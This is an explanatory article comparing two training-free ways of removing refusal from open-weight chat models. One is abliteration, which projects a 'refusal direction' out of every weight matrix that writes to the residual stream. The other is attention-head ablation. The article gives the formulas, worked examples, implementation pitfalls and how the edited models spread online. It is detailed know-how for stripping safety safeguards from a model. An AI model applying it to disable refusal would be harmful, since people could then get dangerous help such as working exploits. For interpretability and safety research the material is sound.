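# Abliteration and attention-head ablation: two ways of removing refusal from a language model, and what each changes

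## Refusal in language models and the two places to remove it

A refusal is a chat model's reply that declines a request. For example, a user asks for help with a phishing email or an explosive, and the model replies that it is sorry but cannot help. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and after this stage it does not consistently refuse requests. Developers then use a second, far shorter stage of training, called fine-tuning, to teach it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from May 2026, the big companies employ large numbers of people to show their models when and how to refuse.

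Anyone who has a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, can remove refusal, and two of the ways to do it need no further training. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce one particular internal signal that normally appears when it receives a harmful request. Attention-head ablation switches off a few of the model's components, called attention heads.

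Either edit is worth making only because refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, distinguishes what a model has learned from what it will provide, and its figures support the distinction. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism put harmful requests to 27 models under different stated motives. With the technical content held fixed, changing the motive from doing harm to doing research raised the share of requests that the models fulfilled from 17 to 42 percent. A change of stated motive would not restore deleted knowledge. The same article describes an earlier attack in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for a few dollars, removed the safety behaviour from a commercial model. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model a science, so the model must already have learned any science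 it explained afterwards.

### The residual stream and its writers

Nearly all chat models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, a list of some thousands of numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table, and every layer of the model then adds to it twice. In simplified form, the description that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give of one layer comes to this:

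x_mid = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

x_next = x_mid + m

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the layer, each h is the output of one attention head, and m is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron). After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. Each one copies something from earlier tokens and adds the result to the current token's vector, whereas the MLP transforms each token's vector separately. This matters for refusal because the model begins its reply from the vector of the prompt's last token, which is often a formatting token with no meaning of its own. If the word "ransomware" appears twenty tokens earlier, some head has to copy information about it forward before any MLP at the end of the prompt can use it.

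Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding, all the head outputs and all the MLP outputs. Any component that contributes a term to that sum can be called a "writer". Each writer's contribution enters the stream through a weight matrix, and there are few enough of these matrices to go through them all. Both edits depend on this structure but use it differently.

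### How a concept can be a direction

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and a direction as an arrow on that sheet. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, have found that many concepts correspond to directions. The further a token's vector extends in a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present. This may not hold for every concept, so researchers have to check each one.

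The usual way to estimate the arrow is to average the model's vectors over a set of harmful requests, then subtract their average over a set of harmless ones. This is called the difference in means. The example below uses invented data, with two numbers per vector instead of thousands.

| Request | Vector | Amount along r |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 8) | 8.2 |
| Harmful | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| Harmful | (7, 4) | 7.4 |
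| Harmless | (4, 0) | 2.4 |
| Harmless | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Harmless | (0, 4) | 3.2 |

The harmful average is (5, 6) and the harmless average is (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The amount of any vector along r is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. Neither number separates the groups by itself. One harmful request has a first number of 3 while a harmless one has 4, and both groups include a request whose second number is 4. Along r, the two groups are far apart. At right angles to r, both groups have the same three values (2.4, −0.4 and −3.2). That variation could be the topic or tone of the request, and subtracting one average from the other cancels it.

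In real data, the subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, so if the harmful requests were also longer, the arrow would partly represent length. Even well-matched sets differ in two ways, since the requests are harmful and the model is about to refuse them. Arditi and colleagues therefore use the name "refusal direction" to describe the arrow's effect. They write that it may represent harm, danger, or something people have no word for. In the 13 chat models they examined, removing the direction suppressed refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

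### Two edits

Suppose one attention head adds (2, 1) to the stream. This is 2 units along r plus a remainder of (0.8, −0.6) at right angles to r. Suppose also that an MLP adds (3, 4), which is 5 units along r with no remainder.

Weight projection, the core operation in abliteration, changes the matrix of every writer so that none can add anything along r. The head now adds only its remainder, (0.8, −0.6), and the MLP adds nothing. This removes only one direction out of thousands, but at every layer and for every token, on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. If r carries anything besides refusal, that is lost too. Directional ablation achieves the same effect without changing the weights, by removing the component along r while the model runs.

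Attention-head ablation selects a few heads and sets their output to zero. The head in the example then adds (0, 0), so the model loses its 2 units along r and the rest of its output, whatever purpose that served. The MLP still adds its 5 units. Whether the model still refuses depends on how much of the refusal signal came through the chosen heads and how much the other components still supply, which nobody can predict from the design of the edit. The group that found the refusal direction first looked for individual components, but turned to directions after this gave them only a rough outline of a circuit and little insight.

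### Counting refusals

To test whether an edit worked, an experimenter sends the model a batch of harmful requests and measures the refusal rate, which is the share it declines. An easy way to count refusals is to search each reply for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues did this with phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and scored any match as a refusal. They also used a judge model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, which classifies each reply as safe or unsafe, given the request. The two scores often disagree, even if the judge makes no mistakes, because they measure different things.

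| Reply to a harmful request | Phrase list | Safety judge |
|---|---|---|
| Declines in a stock phrase | Refusal | Safe |
| Declines in unusual words | No refusal | Safe |
| Apologises, then supplies the content | Refusal | Unsafe |
| Gibberish, or rambling off the subject | No refusal | Safe |
| Answers the request | No refusal | Unsafe |

Models often apologise and then comply. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, 57 percent of replies were full refusals, and the next largest category, at 15 percent, gave a warning and then the content. A phrase list could count both groups as refusals, giving a refusal rate of 72 percent.

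Gibberish is the bigger problem when comparing edits, because a model too damaged to finish a sentence has a refusal rate of zero. *Guardrails Under Test* makes the related point that confident nonsense doesn't help an attacker. A safety judge catches some of this, but it may still rate fluent, incorrect instructions as unsafe. A low refusal rate therefore means little without a check for coherence, that is, whether the output is meaningful text that answers the request.

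Published refusal rates also come from very uneven tests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, reports an uploader's own figure of 7.5 percent for an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested two abliterated models on six sensitive prompts and got rates between 0 and 17 percent, where 17 percent is a single refusal. Fafuła offers the numbers only as a check that the models match their labels.

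### The name and its spread

Allen Newell borrowed the word "ablation" from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, using it to mean removing part of a system to learn what that part contributes. "Abliteration" dates from the weeks after Arditi and colleagues first described the refusal direction online, in late April 2024. On 7 May, failspy uploaded *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated*, an edited version of Meta's Llama 3, to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The card for a later version, reposted as *Exllama v2 failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*, gives the derivation as "Ablate + obliterated = Abliterated". failspy wanted a word to distinguish the model from the "uncensored" ones that people were already making by fine-tuning.

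In the *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, failspy described the first abliterated model as tuned like the original in every respect except refusal. But failspy also wrote that nobody had tested it extensively, and that it might still refuse, misunderstand the request or lecture the user about ethics.

In June 2024, Labonne's *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* turned the procedure into a tutorial, which Fafuła credits with popularising the term. Fafuła calls abliteration the standard recipe behind popular uncensored models and names the uploader huihui-ai as the source of the largest public catalogue. Software later automated the procedure, most notably Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's tool Heretic. Removing refusal, which the head of one AI security company described to NPR as formerly the job of "the data scientist", can now be done on a cheap laptop.

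Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by the end of May 2026, NPR reports. They outnumber models whose makers removed the guardrails by other methods, according to NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 for July 2026, but that figure covers models with any of three tags ("abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic"), so the two totals do not show a trend. The 6,000 models are also not all separate edits. The page for failspy's first model lists 16 compressed copies, five further fine-tunes and a merge with another model, all derived from the same edit.

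The numbers matter more because the models have become more capable. An edited Llama of 8 billion parameters had little to offer an attacker in 2024. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. Anthropic also found that, with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. A company can withdraw access to a model it runs itself, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. In early October, Hugging Face took down one version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking, but other abliterated models from the same uploader stayed up.

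People also have legitimate reasons to want such models. Security researchers need help with attacks so they can defend against them, and police may want to simulate a plot. Andy Arditi, whose work made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" about it. Weidmann has no such doubts, and says the edit "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else. There is already evidence against the claim that it does nothing else. Fafuła gave original and abliterated models a forecasting task that the originals never refused, and the abliterated models still made different forecasts.

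## What projecting the refusal direction out of the weights does

Weidmann claims that abliteration removes refusal and does nothing else. Part of this claim is algebraic and easy to check, because one formula gives exactly what the edit subtracts from each component that writes to the residual stream. The formula is much less informative about how a network of many layers behaves afterwards.

### The two formulas

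Let x be the residual-stream vector of one token at one point in the model. It is a column of d numbers, where d is the width of the stream. The refusal direction r is also a column of d numbers, and its length is 1. A raised T turns a column into a row, so rᵀx means multiplying r and x entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives a single number, the amount of x along r. Directional ablation, as Arditi and colleagues define it, is

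x' = x − r(rᵀx)

The term r(rᵀx) is the arrow r, stretched to the amount that x has along it. Multiplying both sides by rᵀ confirms that nothing along r remains:

rᵀx' = rᵀx − (rᵀr)(rᵀx) = rᵀx − rᵀx = 0

The last step works because rᵀr is the squared length of r, which is 1. If r had length 2, the formula would subtract four times the correct amount.

The subtraction has to be repeated because the next layer can add a component along r again. Arditi and colleagues apply it after every attention step and every MLP, in all layers and for all tokens. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies directional ablation to a different behaviour in an 80-layer model and projects at all 80 layers for the same reason.

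Weight projection makes the change at the source. Each writer ends in a matrix W, which turns the writer's own internal vector t into its contribution to the stream, Wt. The matrix has d rows, and one column for each number in t. The product Wt is a mixture of those columns: t₁ times the first column, plus t₂ times the second, and so on. If no column has any component along r, no mixture of them can have one either. The edit is

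W' = W − r(rᵀW)

Here rᵀW is a row of numbers, each giving the amount of one column of W along r. The edit therefore does to every column what directional ablation does to x. For any input t, the writer now adds

W't = Wt − r(rᵀWt)

which is its old output minus the part along r. A layer stores the matrices of all its attention heads side by side as one large matrix, so a single projection covers every head in the layer.

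### Why the two agree

Arditi and colleagues prove that projecting the refusal direction out of the weights once gives the same model as removing it from the activations at every step, provided the edit covers every component that writes to the residual stream. The proof follows the stream from the bottom of the network to the top.

A token's embedding e is one column of the embedding matrix, so weight projection turns it into e − r(rᵀe). Directional ablation, applied right after the lookup, gives the same vector. Both models therefore start with the same residual stream, with no component along the refusal direction r.

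Now suppose that the two streams still agree at some later point, with rᵀx = 0. The next writer receives the same input in both models, so it computes the same t. In the model with directional ablation, the writer adds Wt in full and the ablation then acts on the sum:

(x + Wt) − r(rᵀ(x + Wt)) = x − r(rᵀx) + Wt − r(rᵀWt)

The term r(rᵀx) is zero by assumption, which leaves x + W't, the same value the model with edited weights has at this point. The two streams are equal again and still have no component along r, so the same argument applies to every later module that writes to the stream, up to the last layer.

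Some components that write to the residual stream also add a bias, a vector b that does not depend on the input. The refusal direction r must be projected out of the bias too, b' = b − r(rᵀb), or the bias would add the same amount along r back into the stream each time. Arditi and colleagues project r out of the embedding matrix, the positional embedding matrix if the model has one, the attention output matrices, the MLP output matrices, and any output biases.

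Because projecting the direction out of the weights is equivalent to subtracting it while the model runs, a researcher can first test a direction by subtraction, which is easy to undo, and the results will also hold for the edited weights. The edited weights run in ordinary software with no extra step.

### What a rank-one edit leaves alone

The edit subtracts the matrix r(rᵀW), which is a column, r, times a row, rᵀW. Every column of this matrix is a multiple of r, so the matrix has rank one. Subtracting it can change W's output only along r, however large W is.

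Take any direction s at right angles to r, so that sᵀr = 0. Then

sᵀW' = sᵀW − (sᵀr)(rᵀW) = sᵀW

Projecting the refusal direction r out of a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream doesn't change the matrix's output, for a given input, in any direction orthogonal to r. Those directions span d − 1 of the stream's d dimensions.

Projecting out the refusal direction affects some components more than others, as an example in three dimensions shows. Let the refusal direction be r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let three attention heads and an MLP write to the residual stream.

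| Writer | Adds before the edit | Amount along r | Adds after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 4, 1) | 5 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Head B | (1, 2, 2) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24, 2) |
| Head C | (4, −3, 2) | 0 | (4, −3, 2) |
| MLP | (1.5, 2, 0) | 2.5 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Sum | (9.5, 5, 5) | 9.7 | (3.68, −2.76, 5) |

For head A, the amount along r is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5. Five times r is (3, 4, 0), and subtracting that from (3, 4, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1). Almost all of head A's output lay along r, but the small remainder could be something useful, such as the topic of the request. The MLP wrote only along r, so it now adds nothing. Head C writes just as strongly as head A in the first two positions, but the edit does not change its output because 0.6 × 4 and 0.8 × (−3) cancel out.

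Directional ablation gives the same total. It subtracts 9.7 times r, which is (5.82, 7.76, 0), from the original sum, (9.5, 5, 5), leaving (3.68, −2.76, 5). Projecting each writer's output and then adding gives the same vector as adding the outputs first and then projecting.

Although the edit is rank one, it slightly changes nearly every number in every edited matrix, because a real refusal direction has a non-zero entry in nearly every position. Young (2026) notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that the edit also changes the lengths of the matrices' rows, which alters the scale of the activations. Some later variants of abliteration restore the original row lengths.

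### Writers that the edit misses

The proof needs the same r, at full strength, in every writer. Abliteration as people practise it often departs from this.

Weight projection usually leaves the embedding unedited. *WRDO* (2026) changes only the attention output and MLP output matrices, and Heretic edits the same two kinds, according to Young. Suppose a token's embedding has 0.5 units along the refusal direction r. Directional ablation would remove them at the first step. With weight projection, they stay in the token's residual stream up to the last layer, because the edited matrices can neither add nor subtract anything along r.

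Leaving the token embeddings unprojected may matter less than it seems. In most chat formats, the reply begins from the same formatting token whether the request is about yoga or ransomware, so the component of that token's embedding along r cannot distinguish the two requests. An attention head can still detect the component along r in the embedding of the word "ransomware", but it can pass that information on only by writing it in another direction.

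Mixture-of-experts models have more output matrices to edit, so it is easier to miss some. Each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, each with its own output matrix, and uses only a few of them for each token. An edit that skips some experts therefore works for some tokens and not for others. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) covers four models, including one mixture-of-experts model. It removes the direction from the activations while the models run, which avoids the problem.

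Weight projection and directional ablation also stop being equivalent when each layer has its own refusal direction. *WRDO* computes a direction for every layer, and Heretic can too. After weight projection, a component in layer 5 adds nothing along layer 5's direction, but it can still add something along layer 20's. Directional ablation at layer 20 would remove that contribution from the residual stream, while weight projection at layer 20 only stops that layer's components from adding more.

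The last departure is partial strength. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) writes the edit with a strength factor α:

W' = W − α r(rᵀW)

With α = 1 this is the full projection, and with α = 0.5 each writer keeps half of its component along r. Suppose two writers each add 4 units along r. Halving both in the weights leaves 2 + 2 = 4 units. If the stream's component along r is instead halved after each writer while the model runs, the first 4 units become 2, the second writer brings the total to 6, and halving again leaves 3. Editing the stream repeatedly reduces what earlier writers added, so over dozens of layers the two results differ widely. They match only at α = 1, when both methods leave zero.

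### Models that rescale a module's output

In some models the equivalence fails even if every matrix gets the full edit, because the model changes each output after the matrix has produced it.

Transformers normalise their vectors to keep them a manageable size. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square (a measure of the typical size of its entries), then multiplies each entry by a learned number called its gain. Most models normalise the vector that enters an attention or MLP module. The Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 models that Young tested also normalise the module's output before adding it to the stream. In these models, the projection acts too early, because it changes the output before it is normalised.

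A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and an edited module produces (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If the gains are 1 and 2, the vector becomes (0.8, −1.2), and its component along r becomes 0.48 − 0.96 = −0.48. Stretching one axis more than the other has tilted the vector, so it is no longer at right angles to r. Dividing by the root mean square changes the −0.48 to about −0.68, but division cannot make it zero.

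The general formula in Young for what reaches the stream along r is

(γ ⊙ r)ᵀu / rms(u)

where u is the module's output, rms(u) is its root mean square, γ is the list of gains, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If all the gains are equal, the expression is a multiple of rᵀu, which the edit has set to zero. If they differ, something generally leaks through. The leak depends on u and so varies with the prompt, which means that, unlike the constant from an unedited formatting token, it could still carry information about whether a request is harmful. Directional ablation does not leak in this way, since it acts on the stream after the module has added its output.

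The leak's contribution to the remaining refusal is harder to determine. The formula suggests closing the leak by making the output orthogonal to γ ⊙ r instead of r. Young tested a gain-corrected version of abliteration on four models with this design, and refusal fell by a further 3.1 to 19.9 percentage points in all four. But in two of them, including the one with the largest drop in refusal, the corrected edit also changed the model's outputs more and reduced average ability by 8.1 and 21.4 points. Some of the extra drop in refusal may therefore come from a stronger edit rather than from closing the leak.

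### Zero is not the normal amount

Both formulas set the component along r to zero, which assumes that zero is its normal value for a harmless request. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that this assumption is unjustified. Typical activations often lie far from the zero vector, and those for a harmless request normally have a nonzero component along r.

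In the earlier example of six invented requests, where r = (0.6, 0.8), the harmless requests averaged (2, 2), which is 2.8 units along r, and the harmful ones averaged (5, 6), which is 7.8 units. Directional ablation moves both averages to the same point, (0.32, −0.24), so the model can no longer distinguish the groups by their averages, which is the aim. But every one of the six requests had at least 2.4 units along r before the edit, so removing that component gives the later layers activations of a kind they may never have received in training.

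The alternative is to reset the component to its normal harmless value. If μ is the average harmless activation, the operation is

x' = x − r(rᵀx) + r(rᵀμ)

In the example, this moves the harmful average from 7.8 units to 2.8, which puts it at (2, 2), the same point as the harmless average. The harmless average does not move. A function that multiplies and then adds a constant is called affine, hence the paper's title, while one without the constant is linear. Weight projection needs an extra bias to produce the constant, because a projected matrix adds nothing along r.

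Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on ten models. The most informative case was Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that processes text with a running memory instead of a transformer's attention. Plain directional ablation made it print scraps of digits and punctuation, but with the constant added it wrote fluent text and complied. After examining the activations, the researchers concluded that setting the component to zero was too strong an intervention in this model, unlike in Llama 2. This evidence comes from one printed example in one model that isn't a transformer. The 13 transformers in the original study stayed coherent with the component at zero, so the objection cannot apply equally to every model.

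In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found the same fault in transformers, though only at the last layer. They measured the cosine of the angle between the activations there and the refusal direction, which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average was 0.32 for harmful requests and −0.28 for harmless ones. Setting the component along the refusal direction to zero therefore disturbs harmless text almost as much as harmful text, and in the opposite direction. This happens because last-layer activations for all kinds of text cluster around one shared direction, far from zero, and the refusal direction partly overlaps with it.

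Their own correction changes r but keeps the zero point unchanged. They subtract the component of r that lies along the average harmless activation, then rescale r to length 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, the harmless average along r moved from −0.28 to 0, and the harmful average rose from 0.32 to 0.58. The edit substantially reworded 26 percent of harmless answers, down from 44 percent, and the model answered far more harmful requests. In Gemma-2-9B, plain ablation at the last layer turned half of the outputs into repetitive gibberish, and the corrected direction reduced this to 1 percent.

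Dang and Ngo also tried adding the affine constant at the same layer. This kept Gemma-2-9B from collapsing too, which supports the diagnosis that the zero point was at fault. Adding the constant keeps all of r, so it removes more of the refusal signal than the corrected r does, but it also disturbs harmless text in models where r overlaps strongly with the shared direction. In three such models, the share of harmless answers it reworded was 39 to 46 percentage points higher than with the corrected r. Rewording does not necessarily make an answer worse, and a judge model rarely preferred the original answers by much. The exception was Gemma-2-9B with the constant added, where the judge rated 28 percent of the answers worse than the originals and 4.5 percent better.

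### What the formulas leave open

The algebra proves only that the stream contains nothing along r. Concluding that the model cannot refuse, or that it has lost nothing else, also requires knowing what r represents and how the rest of the network responds to its absence. The algebra alone therefore does not justify the claim in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* that a model with projected weights "loses its ability to represent, and therefore execute, refusal responses".

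A difference in means can capture the harmfulness of the requests as well as the coming refusal. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* cites work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate representations of harmfulness and refusal. In that work, jailbreak prompts suppressed refusal without changing the model's internal representation of the request as harmful. Young also cites a result by Petrov in which harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones by topic gave no working refusal direction. This suggests that the usual direction captures more than refusal.

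*Projected Abliteration*, a post on Hugging Face, provides further evidence from Gemma 3 12B, where the refusal direction had a negative component along the harmless direction. The post interprets the refusal direction as a push towards refusal combined with a push away from compliance, and argues that removing the second part is unjustified. This explanation is speculative, but the overlap with ordinary activations was measured, and Dang and Ngo found such an overlap in other models.

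A direction could also affect only the wording of a refusal. Near the end of the network, the residual stream is close to a list of scores for the next word, so a direction found there might only represent the word "I" at the start of "I cannot". Projecting it out would stop the model from using its usual opening but not from refusing. Arditi and colleagues excluded directions from the last layers for this reason.

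Even with a perfect r, the formulas describe each writer's output for a given input, and the edit changes the inputs. In the three-dimensional example, the MLP's input includes the heads' outputs. Once head A adds (0, 0, 1) instead of (3, 4, 1), the MLP will generally compute something other than (1.5, 2, 0). The projection guarantees that the MLP's new output has nothing along r, but the output may not be zero, and the part at right angles to r may differ from before.

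*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives an exact formula for how a weight edit changes the edited component's own contribution. Predicting the whole network's behaviour by simple addition and subtraction also requires assuming that every other component contributes what it did before. This is generally false, because editing an attention head also changes the output of the unedited MLP in the same layer. Khemais trained small transformers on an artificial task and compared 39 edits. The more an edit disturbed other components, the less accurately this method predicted the edited network's behaviour (a rank correlation of −0.83, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). These networks are far smaller than any chat model and had no refusal behaviour, so the exact correlation may not hold for chat models.

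Part of the disturbance comes from normalisation. In the three-dimensional example, the sum shrinks from a length of 11.8 to 6.8. Its third number stays at 5, but dividing by the shorter length makes that number 74 percent larger in the next module's input. This increase is unrealistically large because most of the example's vector lay along r. For an activation with a cosine of 0.32 to r, the average for harmful requests in Llama-3.2-3B, normalisation makes the remaining components about 6 percent larger than they would have been without the projection. Switching off a head has a similar effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that zeroing one head in the last layer of a small model can shorten the stream by around 5 percent.

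Later layers can also compensate for what an edit removes. Researchers have seen this after switching off attention layers and named it the Hydra effect, a term Khemais cites. After a complete projection, later layers cannot write anything back along r, but they could still produce a refusal through another direction.

A rank-one change can alter a model's wording even when the direction removed is random. *From Behavior to Mechanism* included this as a control in an experiment on replies that derail. Projecting out the direction for derailing reduced derailed replies from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in a repeat. Projecting out a random direction, one dimension out of thousands, did not stop the derailing, but it still changed the wording of 42 of the 50 replies, and of 44 in the repeat. A plausible reason is that two candidate words often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny shift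 changes which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then follows from the new word.

Only at the last layer can the algebra follow an edit all the way to the next word, since nothing comes after it except a normalisation and the conversion into word scores. Dang and Ngo derive the result:

new scores = k (old scores − √d · c · f)

Here c is the cosine between the activation and r, and f is a fixed list of how much r raises each vocabulary word's score. The positive number k does not affect which word scores highest. The formula correctly predicted the first word piece in 96.1 percent of the edited models' replies. The effect of an edit in an earlier layer passes through attention and MLPs before reaching the output, and no such formula exists for it.

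The first word of a reply does not determine whether the model refuses. With the corrected direction removed, Gemma-2-9B no longer began its replies with a refusal, but in 116 of 240 cases it refused a little later, after an opening such as "Here's the thing".

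## What switching off attention heads does instead

Attention-head ablation removes the entire output of a few attention heads and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, whereas weight projection removes one direction from the output of every component that writes to the residual stream. Researchers developed head ablation to measure what heads do, years before anyone used it on refusal. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits the method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, and found that most contributed very little.

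### Removing terms from a sum

At each token, a head computes a set of attention weights, one for that token and one for each token before it. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head mixes the tokens' vectors in those proportions and multiplies the mixture by a fixed matrix. For the token at position t, its output is

h = M(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₜxₜ)

where the a's are the attention weights, the x's are the tokens' normalised vectors and M is the matrix. The weights determine which tokens the head reads from, and M determines what it writes as a result. This second step is purely linear, as *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) points out. A head that reads equally from two tokens therefore writes the average of what it would write for each one alone.

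Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, write a layer's attention output as the sum of its heads' outputs:

Attn = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

Switching off head 2 deletes one term:

Attn' = Attn − h₂

Projection subtracts r(rᵀAttn) instead, the part of the whole sum that lies along r.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, where r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), three heads and an MLP together added (9.5, 5, 5), whose component along r is 9.7. Head A contributed (3, 4, 1) to that sum. Switching off head A leaves (6.5, 1, 4), whose component along r is 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.7. It also lowers the third coordinate from 5 to 4, although that coordinate doesn't affect the component along r. Projection left (3.68, −2.76, 5), which has no component along r and keeps the third coordinate at 5.

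As with projection, this arithmetic leaves out the effect on later components, including on which tokens later heads read from. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to limit these effects. The experimenter records all the attention weights from the intact model, then switches the head off and runs the model again with the recorded weights. Later heads read from the same tokens as before, although the content they read has changed. In that study, switching heads off gave similar results with and without the recorded weights.

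### Zeroing, averaging and flattening

Setting a head's output to zero treats zero as the neutral value, which is the assumption that Marshall and colleagues criticised in directional ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over many prompts, and δ(x) is the part that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation replaces the output with μ, so it removes only δ(x).

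Zeroing and averaging differ most for a head that adds nearly the same thing every time. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) borrows an example from the researcher Neel Nanda, of a head that always adds 100 to the stream. The 100 carries no information about the prompt, but later layers depend on it, so zeroing the head can do serious damage. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zeroing more aggressive, since a cut-down model had to keep more of its components to go on working when the missing ones added zero instead of their averages. The gap can also be small. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads most important for school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell by 41 percent with zeroing and 36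 percent with averaging.

When a head's output is replaced with its average, the choice of prompts to average over can determine the effect on refusal. If they are harmful requests, the average contains the refusal signal, so the head would keep supplying it. Averaging over harmless requests makes the head behave as it normally does when there is nothing to refuse. *Thinking Sparks!* shows how a poor choice of prompts can hide a difference. In a pilot test, replacing the outputs of five heads important for reasoning with their averages cut a maths score from about 60 to about 50. Doing the same to five heads that mattered before the model's reasoning training had about the same effect, so the main experiments used zeroing.

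Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, introduced a different operation, which they call "undifferentiated attention". It changes which tokens a head reads from and leaves M alone. A head gives each token a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Zhou and colleagues multiply all the scores by a tiny number ε. Because e^(εz) is then close to 1 + εz, the weight on token i becomes

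aᵢ ≈ (1 + εzᵢ) / (t + ε(z₁ + … + zₜ)) ≈ 1/t

The head now attends equally to all t tokens. Suppose head A normally attends only to the word "ransomware" in a 20-token prompt, and gets its 5 units along r from that word. If the other tokens contribute nothing along r, the flattened head adds 5/20 = 0.25 units. Anything M extracts equally from every token keeps its full size.

The table compares these operations on head A under three assumptions: head A's average output on harmless requests is (0.6, 0.8, 1), every token contributes equally to its third number, and the other writers' outputs do not change in response.

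| Edit | Head A adds | Sum of the four writers | Amount along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 1) | (9.5, 5, 5) | 9.7 |
| Head A set to zero | (0, 0, 0) | (6.5, 1, 4) | 4.7 |
| Head A set to its harmless average | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | (7.1, 1.8, 5) | 5.7 |
| Head A's attention flattened | (0.15, 0.2, 1) | (6.65, 1.2, 5) | 4.95 |
| r projected out of all four writers | (0, 0, 1) | (3.68, −2.76, 5) | 0 |

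Flattening can also make a head write more than before. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that heads may read from the start-of-text token when no other token gives a strong signal. Such a head is more or less idle, and flattening would make it write a blend of the whole prompt. If the model then stops refusing, the cause could be either the loss of the head's original output or the blend that replaced it. This ambiguity affects how to interpret the results of Zhou and colleagues, who found that in Llama-2 flattening selected heads greatly weakened refusal while zeroing did almost nothing, and that the two methods picked out mostly different heads.

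The names are no guide to which operation a paper used. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) flattens attention and calls it mean ablation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put zeroing, averaging and resampling (inserting the component's output from another prompt) on a single scale. They studied how models judge statements true or false, but the formula also works for harmful and harmless requests:

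dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is 2(m − v)/Δ, where v is the inserted value, m is the midpoint between the component's normal values for the two classes, and Δ is the other class's value minus the original value. A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives it its normal value for the opposite class. Head A has 5 units along r on the harmful request and 1 on a typical harmless one, so m = 3 and Δ = −4. Inserting the harmless average gives a dose of 2(3 − 1)/(−4) = −1. Inserting zero gives −1.5, which moves the head further from its original value than a typical harmless request would. Zeroing a head is therefore a stronger intervention than "switching off" suggests, and its strength varies from prompt to prompt.

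### The two edits side by side

| | Weight projection | Attention-head ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Writers it changes | All heads and MLPs | A few chosen heads |
| What each of them loses | Its component along r | Its whole output, or the part that depends on the prompt |
| Equivalent while the model runs | Directional ablation | Replacing the heads' outputs |
| Change to the weights | Subtract r(rᵀW) from each output matrix | Shrink matrices inside each chosen head |
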